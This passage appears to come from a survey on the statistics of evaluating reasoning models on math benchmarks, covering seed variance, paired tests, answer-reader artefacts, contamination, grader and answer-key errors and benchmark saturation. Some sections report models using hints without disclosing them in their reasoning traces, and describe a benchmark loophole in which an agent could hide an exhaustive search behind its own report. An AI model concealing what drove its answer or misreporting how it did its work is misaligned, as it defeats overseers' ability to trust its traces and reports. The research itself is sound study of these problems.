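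The last term improves precision without any extra testing when the models tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose model A solves 9 of 30 problems and model B solves 12, a difference of 10 percentage points. The unpaired standard error is 12.2 points. If B solves the same nine problems as A and three more, the paired standard error is only 5.5 points. If B solves eight problems that A missed but misses five that A solved, the paired standard error is 11.9 points, almost the same as without pairing.

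The exact version for small sets, McNemar's test, uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The probability that B solved all three of three such problems is then 1/8, or 1/4 in a two-sided test, which also counts the case where A solved all three, so a 10-point lead of this kind is weak evidence. To get below the usual 5% threshold in the two-sided test with no losses, B needs six new problems, which is a gain of 20 points on a 30-problem exam. Most papers on small models report much smaller gains.

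Averaging over repeated answers makes much smaller gains detectable, provided the comparison is paired. In Wang's example on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points to reach the 5% threshold with one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of problems typically contributes less than half as much to the paired error as sampling does. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems, but pairing largely cancels it when the two models are similar, and averaging then reduces the remaining sampling error.

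A reader can't do any of this from two published averages, because a paired test needs the result for each problem.

### Nine models, twenty seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores change with the evaluation seed, which controls the random choices made when sampling answers. They ran nine open models with 20 seeds each on the 2024 AIME, AMC23 and MATH-500. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and each was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained further from such a distilled model, or fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

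One paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15 is hard to believe as a standard deviation. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, and it only gets that high if the model has an even chance on every problem. In the paper's later retests, no model has a standard deviation above 8.9 points on either the 2024 or the 2025 AIME. The 15 may be closer to the gap between high and low runs. Still, even 5 points is enough to reorder most of the small models.

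They then changed one setting at a time:

| What changed | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, five compared | 8 points on the 2024 AIME |
| Evaluation software, two packages compared | 4.5 points on the 2024 AIME |

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, and top-p excludes the improbable ones. Neither changes the model's weights. Hardware can also affect scores because different graphics cards round numbers slightly differently. These differences can change a token, and in a trace of thousands of tokens, one changed token can alter all those that follow.

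These figures are maximums over several models and settings, so they are partly due to chance. With ten runs per cluster, five identical clusters would still show a gap of about 4 points between the best and the worst. The software figure comes from one model averaged over three seeds, and the other model scored 26.6% with both packages. The temperature effect is too large to be mostly noise.

Miller advises against trying to reduce variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable token. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, which triples the variance due to the choice of questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score looks stable because the error now comes from the choice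 of questions, and repeated runs on the same questions can't reveal it. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, low temperatures also reduced accuracy.

They mainly advise averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks and reporting the standard deviation. They also recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model. This is fair to models that need different settings, but the search has to use problems outside the test set. If someone tries eleven temperatures on the 30 test problems and reports the best score, luck will usually have inflated it.

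### Which gains disappeared?

The papers that introduced these models used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from about 3,000 to 32,768, and between 1 and 64 answers per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on the same setup, with ten runs for each AIME and three for MATH-500. The table shows scores for some of the models trained by reinforcement learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, with the standard deviation across runs.

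| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The retest found no significant gain for the Open-RS models, whose reported gains were 10 to 15 points. It also found none for STILL-3 or for Light-R1, which scored 53.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 52.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model it was trained from. Neither of the two L1 models beat its starting point, but this is not a failure, because their training was meant to shorten traces. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

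The Open-RS and Light-R1 gains did disappear, but the paper's verdict on STILL-3 seems too harsh. The paper's headline chart compares the gains with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's 6-point gain on the 2024 AIME has a standard error from sampling of about 2.3 points, so it is probably real on those 30 problems. On the 2025 exam, the gain shrinks to 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6.

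Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model with no earlier fine-tuning on traces. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500, a gain far larger than sampling error, though Qwen's instruction-tuned version scores 74.7%. The gains from fine-tuning on traces from larger models held up best. OpenThinker, for example, scored 26.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model it started from.

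Later results are mostly similar. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four distilled R1 models with 64 answers per problem, then repeated the whole test. No AIME score changed by more than 1.4 points, so enough sampling makes a score on fixed problems repeatable. But scores changed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME that describe the diagrams differently, and by less than 2 points when the instruction was moved from after the question to before it.

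They also found that averaging repeated runs may not help if the software uses the same seed for every repetition, because it may produce the same answers again. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average usually stopped changing after the first repetition, so 16 repetitions gave little more information than one. When they changed that seed, scores moved substantially more than they had between the two full tests with 64 answers, and with certain seeds a small model could match or beat a larger one. A paper could therefore truthfully report an average of 16 answers per problem when the result is effectively from a single run.

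Whether further training raises a model's score can depend on the limit on output length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter R1 model before and after further training. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, its score on the 2024 AIME went from 55.3% to 54.4%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it went from 39.3% to 51.7%. The trained model evidently finishes more of its traces within the short limit. This is useful to anyone who pays by the token, but a reader who saw only the 8,192-token scores would think the model had become much better at mathematics.

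### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

The averaging described so far applies to a single trained model. A claim about a training method also depends on the training seed, which fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, so a different seed produces a different model.

*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes problems a model failed in all 16 attempts, has another model correct the failed attempts with as few edits as possible, and trains on the corrections. Three training runs with the same recipe scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Resampling one trained model's answers typically changed its score by only about 0.6 points.

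If they had trained only once and got the first result, they could have published 74.9 ± 0.6. That error bar would have been correct for that model but useless for judging the method, since the three runs average 58.3% with a standard error of almost 14 points. Sampling more answers from the first model would not have revealed this variation between runs.

Spreads are not always this wide. Training only on problems that a model can't solve is an unusually harsh method. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) repeated ordinary GRPO and a variant of it with three training seeds each. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation between runs was about half a point on MATH-500. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also found fairly stable results across seeds when they fine-tuned larger models on long traces.

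The AIME results from the GRPO repetitions are weaker evidence for the variant than its gains on GSM8K and AMC23. The average on the 2024 exam rose from 8.9% with GRPO to 15.6% with the variant, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points both times. Those figures are consistent with GRPO runs that solved three, three and two problems, and variant runs that solved five, five and four. The gain is an average of two problems per run, and three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

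Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of training seeds for each method. This is expensive, so many papers report several evaluation seeds but only one training run. Deshmukh and colleagues add that even zero-temperature answers didn't repeat exactly, because the server groups requests differently each time, which changes the rounding. They advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about 6 points on AMC23, which has 40 problems.

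### Gains made by the answer reader

None of these error bars helps if the grading program misreads the answers. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) trained four small models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, asking for the final answer after four hash marks. It then graded the same saved responses with two programs. The strict program takes the first number after the hash marks and counts the response as wrong if there isn't one. The lenient program takes the same number, but if there isn't one, it uses the last number in the response.

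| Model | Strict: before | Strict: after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.9 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 |

OLMo-2-7B already scored 81.4% with the lenient reader before training, so about four fifths of its strict gain came from putting the answer where the program looks for it. Qwen2.5-7B showed no gain with the lenient reader. Before training, 150 of its 1,319 responses had a currency sign between the hash marks and the number, so the strict reader couldn't read them. In the pens example, it would accept "8" but not "£8". Those 150 responses could account for up to 11 of the 13.9 points.

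The prompt also affects scores. When Chang and colleagues reworded it, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's score under the strict reader rose from 11.1% to 54.4%, and the apparent gain from training shrank from 64 points to 20.

A lenient reader also makes mistakes, such as crediting the last number in a response when the model didn't offer it as the answer. Two people therefore judged which answer the model gave as final in each of 625 responses. They put the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B at roughly 2 to 5 points, close to the lenient figure. The sample was small, so the 95% interval ran from −27 to +30 points. That is enough to reject most of the 64-point gain found by strict reading, but not to establish that the model improved.

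Models trained to write GSM8K's whole-number answers after hash marks also did so on MATH-500, where the habit turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In one response, the model correctly derived and boxed −50, then wrote 50 after the hash marks. In another, $6 + 9i$ became 69. One trained model wrote a correct boxed answer and a wrong one after the hash marks in 67 of 500 responses, so its score depends on which answer the grader reads.

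A significance test can show that a gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether it comes from better mathematics or better formatting. Chang and colleagues counted how many GSM8K problems Qwen2.5-1.5B solved at least once in 256 attempts, before and after training. When the strict program graded the responses, the model gained 49 problems and lost 5, and McNemar's test gave a $p$-value of about 4 in 10 billion. When Math-Verify, a more flexible program, graded the same responses, the model gained 3 and lost 10, with $p = 0.09$.

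### Faithfulness scores have smaller samples

Small samples affect disclosure rates even more, because only answers that changed to match the hint count. Suppose a researcher gives a model wrong hints on all 30 problems of an AIME year, and it follows five of them. If three of the five reasoning traces admit the hint, the rate is 60%, and one more admission would make it 80%. The exact 95% interval around 60% runs from about 15% to 95%, and it doesn't account for disagreement between graders about what counts as an admission.

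For a standard error of 5 points at a rate near one half, the researcher would need about 100 changed answers. If the model follows one hint in six, that means 600 hinted problems, or twenty years of AIME problems. Using several hints or attempts per problem would reach that count with fewer problems, but the results would not be independent, since a model may treat the same problem the same way each time. Miller gives a correction for such grouped results. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, which asks several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

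Pairing also helps less here, because two models follow hints on different sets of problems, and each model's disclosure rate is calculated only from its own set. If one model follows five hints and another follows eight, there may be only two or three problems where both followed the hint.

Test settings can bias the disclosure rate as well as make it noisier. In Anthropic's hint study, traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it. A tight token limit would therefore cut off more of the traces that omitted the hint before they reached an answer, and the disclosure rate would rise without any change in the model. No study covered here tests this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to report how many traces hit the limit.

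### What a report has to state

For someone else to check a gain, the report needs to give:

- the exact version of the benchmark, the full prompt and where the instruction goes;
- the temperature, top-p and token limit, with the share of responses that reached the limit;
- the number of answers per problem, and whether each had its own seed;
- the inference software and hardware;
- the program that reads the answers, and how many it couldn't read before and after training;
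- the score of every training run, including the failed ones;
- the starting model's score on the same setup, rather than one copied from another paper;
- the raw counts behind any rate, such as three disclosures out of five changed answers.

A paper should also state what its error bar covers, since "± 0.6" could describe variation across repeated answers, repeated training runs or the choice of problems. Ideally, it should also publish the model's responses to each problem. Anyone could then run a paired test or try a different answer reader without access to the model. Having the responses is what allowed Chang and colleagues to grade them twice.

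## Do the findings hold on easier, harder and newer problems?

Most of these measures use only some of a model's answers. A disclosure rate covers only answers that changed to match a hint, and validity studies often inspect only traces that end in a correct answer. Harder problems change which answers are included, so a measure can rise or fall with difficulty even when the model behaves the same way.

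### What difficulty does to each measure

| Measure | On easy problems | On hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Traces are short, so most are easy to follow | Traces are long, and a judge that scores only right answers sees few of them |
| Disclosure rate, right hints | There are few wrong first answers for a hint to change | There are many, but the model may solve some on the second attempt without the hint |
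| Disclosure rate, wrong hints | A model that is sure of its answer follows few hints | It follows more hints, and more answers also change by accident |
| Causal dependence | Edits change few answers because the model doesn't need the trace | Answers vary between runs, so some change for reasons other than the edit |
| Validity of traces with right answers | Most right answers come from valid derivations | Lucky answers make up more of the right ones |
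| ECE | It flatters a model that always states high confidence | It penalises the same model |
| AUROC | It rests on a handful of wrong answers | It rests on a handful of right answers |
| Gain from a new method | The model has little room to improve | The gain is near zero if the problems are out of reach |

The validity row is the least obvious. Suppose that 3 in 10 flawed attempts end in the right answer. On an easy set, a model makes 90 valid attempts and 10 flawed ones, so 3 of its 93 right answers (3%) come with an invalid trace. On a hard set, it makes 30 valid attempts and 70 flawed ones, so 21 of its 51 right answers (41%) do. The share rises because the model makes more flawed attempts, although each is still equally likely to end in the right answer.

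This seems to be what happened on iGSM, where the invalid share of right answers rose steeply with depth. If we exclude the attempts that were both right and valid, between 27% and 30% of the rest reached the right answer at each of 15, 20 and 23 operations, based on the published figures. So the rise comes almost entirely from valid derivations becoming rarer.

The share of lucky answers also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the models gave a wrong answer or unsound reasoning on 88 olympiad-type problems, but their final answer was still right on 59 of these, or about two thirds. Solvers can often guess the answer to such problems from a pattern in small cases.

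Tools that detect wrong answers have a similar problem, because their flags are less reliable when fewer answers are wrong. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), the share of wrong answers ranged from 6.1% to 49.4% across six sets of responses to GSM8K and MATH. If a detector flagged 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, 89% of its flags would be correct on the set with the most errors, compared with 34% on the set with the fewest.

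AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers, but mixing easy and hard problems can inflate it. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 easy problems and gets 90 right, and a confidence of 0.5 on each of 100 hard problems and gets 50 right. Within each set its AUROC is 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence. Over all 200 problems it is 0.74, because confidence is higher on the easy problems, even though it doesn't help identify which answers to the hard problems are wrong.

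### Which trends survive?

The rise in invalid traces still gives users more reason to doubt the steps behind a right answer when the problem is hard than when it is easy. But it isn't evidence that models reason more carelessly or conceal more as problems get harder.

The evidence that disclosure falls on harder problems is weaker. After the extra training in Anthropic's hint study, the model disclosed its use of hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU. But a model gets more GPQA questions wrong without a hint, so more of its switches to the hinted answer are switches to a correct answer. It may have reached some of those answers by solving the problem again rather than by using the hint, and that alone could produce the gap.

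A higher ECE on the AIME than on MATH is weak evidence about calibration by itself. It still holds, though, that a model may be no less confident on harder problems, as was the case for Llama 3.1 8B.

Of these findings, the most likely to hold is that answers depend more on the trace for longer sums. The proposed cause is difficulty, since a model that can't do a sum without writing out steps has to use what it writes.

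Gains from new methods need more careful interpretation because they can depend on problem difficulty. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) dropped GSM8K after preliminary runs because its two models already scored so close to the maximum that a method could add at most a point or two. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several copies of gpt-oss-120b working together on olympiad-type problems. Compared with one copy that could also retry, collaboration added at most about 2 points on the two easiest tiers and about 10 to 20 points on tiers 6 to 9.

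Collaboration may gain more points on hard problems only because there are more failures to remove. Over all the problems, the best arrangement raised accuracy from 78.8% to 89.2%, which removes about half of the failures. If it removed half of them on every tier, the gain in points would be tiny on the easy tiers and large on the hard ones. Researchers claiming that a method works better on hard problems should therefore report the share of failures removed as well as the points gained.

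### When the model has seen the problem

Contamination makes a problem easy for one model and leaves it hard for another, so difficulty labels no longer mean much. Researchers have several ways to look for it:

- They can search the training data for test problems. This requires access to the data, and a search for matching text misses translations and paraphrases.
- They can give the model the first part of a problem and see whether it completes the rest word for word.
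- They can change the names or numbers in a problem and see whether accuracy falls.
- They can write new problems, or use a contest that took place after the model's training ended.

Two well-known studies from 2024 used the last two methods. For GSM1k, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, and some model families scored up to 8% lower on them than on the original. GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple, turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. Both studies tested models that are no longer considered strong, so neither result establishes a limit on current ones.

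A lower score on new problems doesn't prove contamination, because the new problems may be harder. In the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the smallest distilled R1 model scored 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, than on the 2024 exam. That difference has a standard error of about 9 points from the choice of problems alone, so it can't be used to determine whether the model had memorized 2024 problems or the 2025 exam was harder.

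### What Qwen2.5 remembered

The completion test gives much clearer results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and, from the same partial text, answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. The Qwen model's completion rate dropped to zero on problems published after Qwen2.5's release.

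In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so it can only have brought out something the model already had. Shao and colleagues suggest this was a habit of writing Python code while reasoning, which is associated with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math but not in the other model families. They argue that the limit on the size of each update favours whatever the model already does most often. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to memorisation instead. When they trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced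 steady improvement. Both explanations could be true, and either alone would make MATH-500 a poor test of whether a reward taught Qwen2.5 any mathematics.

This affects some of the evidence in earlier sections. Oat-Zero gained 21.8 points on MATH-500, about as much as the 7-billion-parameter version of its starting model gained from random rewards, so the gain may not reflect anything Oat-Zero learned from its reward. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 models also started from Qwen2.5-Math, so a retest of nine models may cover far fewer than nine independent cases.

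Memorized answers can distort the other measures too. A model that has memorized an answer doesn't need its trace, so edits to the trace will change little, and the model may seem to settle on its answer early. It will probably also resist wrong hints and correctly state high confidence. Recall could explain some of the early commitment on MATH-500 in the Qwen models that Li and colleagues tested.

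If a claim has been tested only on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, we therefore don't know whether it holds for other models or problems. Testing it on another model family and on problems newer than the model would both help, but a study that can do only one should probably choose the newer problems. Later Qwen models need their own completion tests, since the result for Qwen2.5 is a reason to check them but doesn't show that they have the same problem.

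### Wrong answer keys and weak graders

Fewer people can check the answers to new and difficult problems. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, reviewed all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH by hand. They edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for checking against a reference answer. The tagged problems include 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that came with a picture and 54 that ask for an estimate. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, has a clean subset of 4,181 problems.

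Some of the faults penalise good behaviour. One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that isn't included. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the grader marked this wrong. GPT-5 said that information was missing in 28 of the 61 picture problems, and one of the two graders counted all 28 replies as errors. Another problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular Harvard-MIT tournament. GPT-5 answered correctly, although nobody could work this out without the question papers. This suggests leaked data, though a lucky guess is possible.

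Ballon and colleagues then had two judge models, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, the small grader released with Omni-MATH, grade the same answers to the clean problems. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that the problem or the answer key was at fault in 14. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. Its errors come to roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers.

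Errors at that rate matter more because they affect some models more than others. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher. Switching graders changes the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking by about 16 points. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first of the five models with GPT-5 mini as the grader, but not with Omni-Judge. The two graders generally disagreed most on the hardest problems, where the choice of grader can hide a real difference between models or create a false one. Yang and colleagues likewise found that their three graders disagreed mainly on hard problems, although they agreed on at least 94% of answers overall.

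A better grader can't correct for errors in the answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since $9 \times 2 - 1 = 17$ divides $9^2 + 2^2 = 85$. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every pair. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key, while Omni-Judge marked it right, but its reasoning was wrong. Eleven of the 100 disagreements involved a wrong or incomplete key, and there may be more such problems where the graders agreed.

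Errors in the answer key also distort measures of reliability. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that is always right and always certain gets an ECE of at least 0.05 and looks overconfident. In a hint test, a hint that is meant to be wrong may be the right answer. These effects are small for weak models, which make far more mistakes than the key contains. For a model that gets nearly everything right, most of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark.

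### When top scores stop differing

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the best models are statistically alike and close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are alike but the ceiling is still far off, they call it stagnated. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth best $s_5$ with the error in that gap:

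$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means that the error is much larger than the gap. Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of problems, which keeps the largest test sets from dominating the comparison.

The five best scores on MATH-500 range from 98.2% to 99.2%, a gap of 1 point. With $n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, the standard error of that gap is 3.4 points, so the gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92. This puts MATH-500 in the highest of five categories.

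This result depends heavily on using the square root of the number of problems. With the full 500 problems, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this setting matters. When they used the full number of problems, fewer than a fifth of the 60 benchmarks they studied stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for interpreting a single value such as 0.92.

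MATH-500 is also saturated by the ordinary statistical test. The one-point gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard is 1.4 standard errors, less than the usual threshold of 1.96. Two scores for DeepSeek R1 differ by the same amount. The leaderboard lists it at 98.3%, a point above the company's own figure from January 2025, though the scores may be for different versions of the model.

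Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation on the index. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of problems grows. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but this comparison is weak because only four of the 60 were private. The index also ignores how far the top scores are from the maximum. LiveBench, a mixed set of regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

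Some developers no longer seem to find MATH-500 useful. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without a MATH-500 score, but cautions that developers can leave out a test for other reasons.

### Where the strongest models stand

As of December 2026, the strongest models solve nearly every contest problem that has a known answer, and they have begun to settle open mathematical questions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K. Progress was much faster on the hardest part of FrontierMath.

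| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 40.7% | 31% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

The first row comes from the original benchmark and the other two from the corrected version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% was 15 of 48 problems, a record at the time. The June scores are from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

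Corrections explain only part of the rise. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the update corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 43. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro had solved all 12 corrected problems and been marked wrong on each under the old answer key, its corrected score would be 27 of 43, or 63%, still far below 88%.

A score of 98% on 43 problems means one miss. henry (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Top scores on formal proof benchmarks are also at or near the maximum. On miniF2F, a set of olympiad problems in Lean and similar languages, the best score rose from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in 2025, and four systems are reported to have solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a formal version of the Putnam contest.

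By June, an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos had each solved one of the problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes Epoch AI's test of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, which a system must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. A system cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, but once one system's solution is published, later systems could have memorised it.

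### Getting more out of old tests

Some researchers prefer to keep the old problems and look at more than the answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) collected only correct solutions to problems that the best earlier models could all solve. A judge model compared a new model's solutions with those of earlier models whose ability was known, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict how the new model would do on harder problems. Averaged over four subjects, these predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

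So the text does contain useful information about whether the answer is right. But mathematics was one of the subjects where the method was less reliable. In three of the five half-years tested, it did no better in mathematics than the simple assumption. It also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, because it had learned from models that reasoned differently.

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-ranks near-tied models with a knockout tournament in which a judge model picks the better of two solutions. On GSM8K, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the order from judging every possible pair. Both orders rely on a judge model's verdicts, so the agreement shows that the tournament is an efficient shortcut but does not show whether either order reflects mathematical ability.

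Another option is to change the task. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 52 hard problems and lets it ask a judge that has the reference solution whether an intermediate claim is true. The model has 20 turns. Unlike grading a single final answer, this rewards a model for finding the weak point in its own argument. It helps less against contamination, since a model that remembers the answer can submit it at once. A faulty reference solution would also mislead both the model and the grader.

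### A target that moves

*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) proposes a test in which each success makes a problem harder, so the problem can still be used afterward. Each of its ten problems asks for a function $f(n)$ whose values mathematicians know only for small $n$. One asks for the length of the shortest Golomb ruler with $n$ marks. A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, and no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The shortest length is 3 for three marks, placed at 0, 1 and 3, and 6 for four marks, placed at 0, 1, 4 and 6. The exact values are known up to 28 marks, and no formula is known.

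The benchmark stores two records for each problem, a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, with $l(n) \le f(n) \le u(n)$ for every $n$. To replace the lower record, a system has to propose a new function $l'$ and prove three things in Lean:

1. $l'(n) \le f(n)$ for every $n$, so the new bound is correct.
2. $l'(n) \ge l(n)$ for every $n$, so it is never worse than the old one.
3. $l'(n_0) > l(n_0)$ for at least one $n_0$, so it is better somewhere.

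For the upper record the inequalities are reversed. Two independent programs check each proof, and an accepted function becomes the one to beat.

A system could exploit a loophole by submitting a program that finds $f(n)$ by trying every ruler. Because $f$ is itself a correct bound, nobody could improve on it. The checks therefore run each new function for every $n$ up to 100 within a fixed computing budget, which rules out exhaustive search in that range. A maintainer then reads the submission and its report to look for a search that starts above 100.

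Manrique and colleagues first ran agents based on Claude Opus 5 for up to an hour per record. These agents had 82 submissions accepted and improved all 20 records. Agents based on newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 for 19 records and Opus 5.5 for one, then continued from those results. They had 60 more submissions accepted and improved 19 of the 20 records again. For a ruler with 28 marks, the upper record fell from 1,570 to the true value of 585, and the lower record rose from 529 to 536.

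These runs show that the benchmark still had room for improvement after one strong system had worked on it. They don't show how much better the newer models are, because those agents had about twice the time and more memory, and could consult GPT-6 Astra. Most of the progress came from formalizing published mathematics in Lean. One agent adapted a public formal proof found on the web, which the rules allow with credit. Only one record might go beyond the literature, and only at particular values. The strongest protection against copying therefore starts where the published results end, and on eight of the ten problems at least one record hasn't reached that point.

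The score is useful for measuring reasoning because it certifies validity on questions without an answer key, but it doesn't certify the agent's account of its work. The last check, for a hidden search, relies partly on the agent's own report of how it found the bound, so someone still has to judge whether that report is faithful.

### From small open models to the strongest ones

Hardly any of the evidence on faithfulness comes from models this strong. Repeating the old tests on them wouldn't provide it, because they solve GSM8K so easily that hints and edits would change almost none of their answers. A low dependence score would then reflect the ease of the problems more than how much the model relies on its written reasoning.

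We also can't extend a trend from small models to large ones, because size hardly mattered in the hint tests on 12 open models. Training probably matters more, but developers rarely publish its details. The failure to predict the first reasoning models from their predecessors is indirectly relevant too. That method estimated ability rather than faithfulness, but the relationship it relied on between traces and ability no longer held once models began to reason in a new way.

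A small model's silent use of a hint is evidence that training on right answers can produce this behaviour, so it is worth looking for in stronger models. But it can't be used to estimate how often stronger models do the same. The faults in the tests carry over to other models and problems because they follow from arithmetic. Re-solved problems will lower any model's disclosure rate, and a harder test will raise the share of lucky answers for any model whose valid derivations become rarer.

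A fairer comparison would give each model its own set of problems, of which it solves about half, and would use only wrong hints. The problems would differ between models, but hints and edits would have similar room to change the answers. For the strongest models, such problems are now close to research mathematics, where reliable answer keys are scarce. The experiment also needs raw traces, which only the developers can read for most closed models.

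## Do the gains from one training method survive a change of test?

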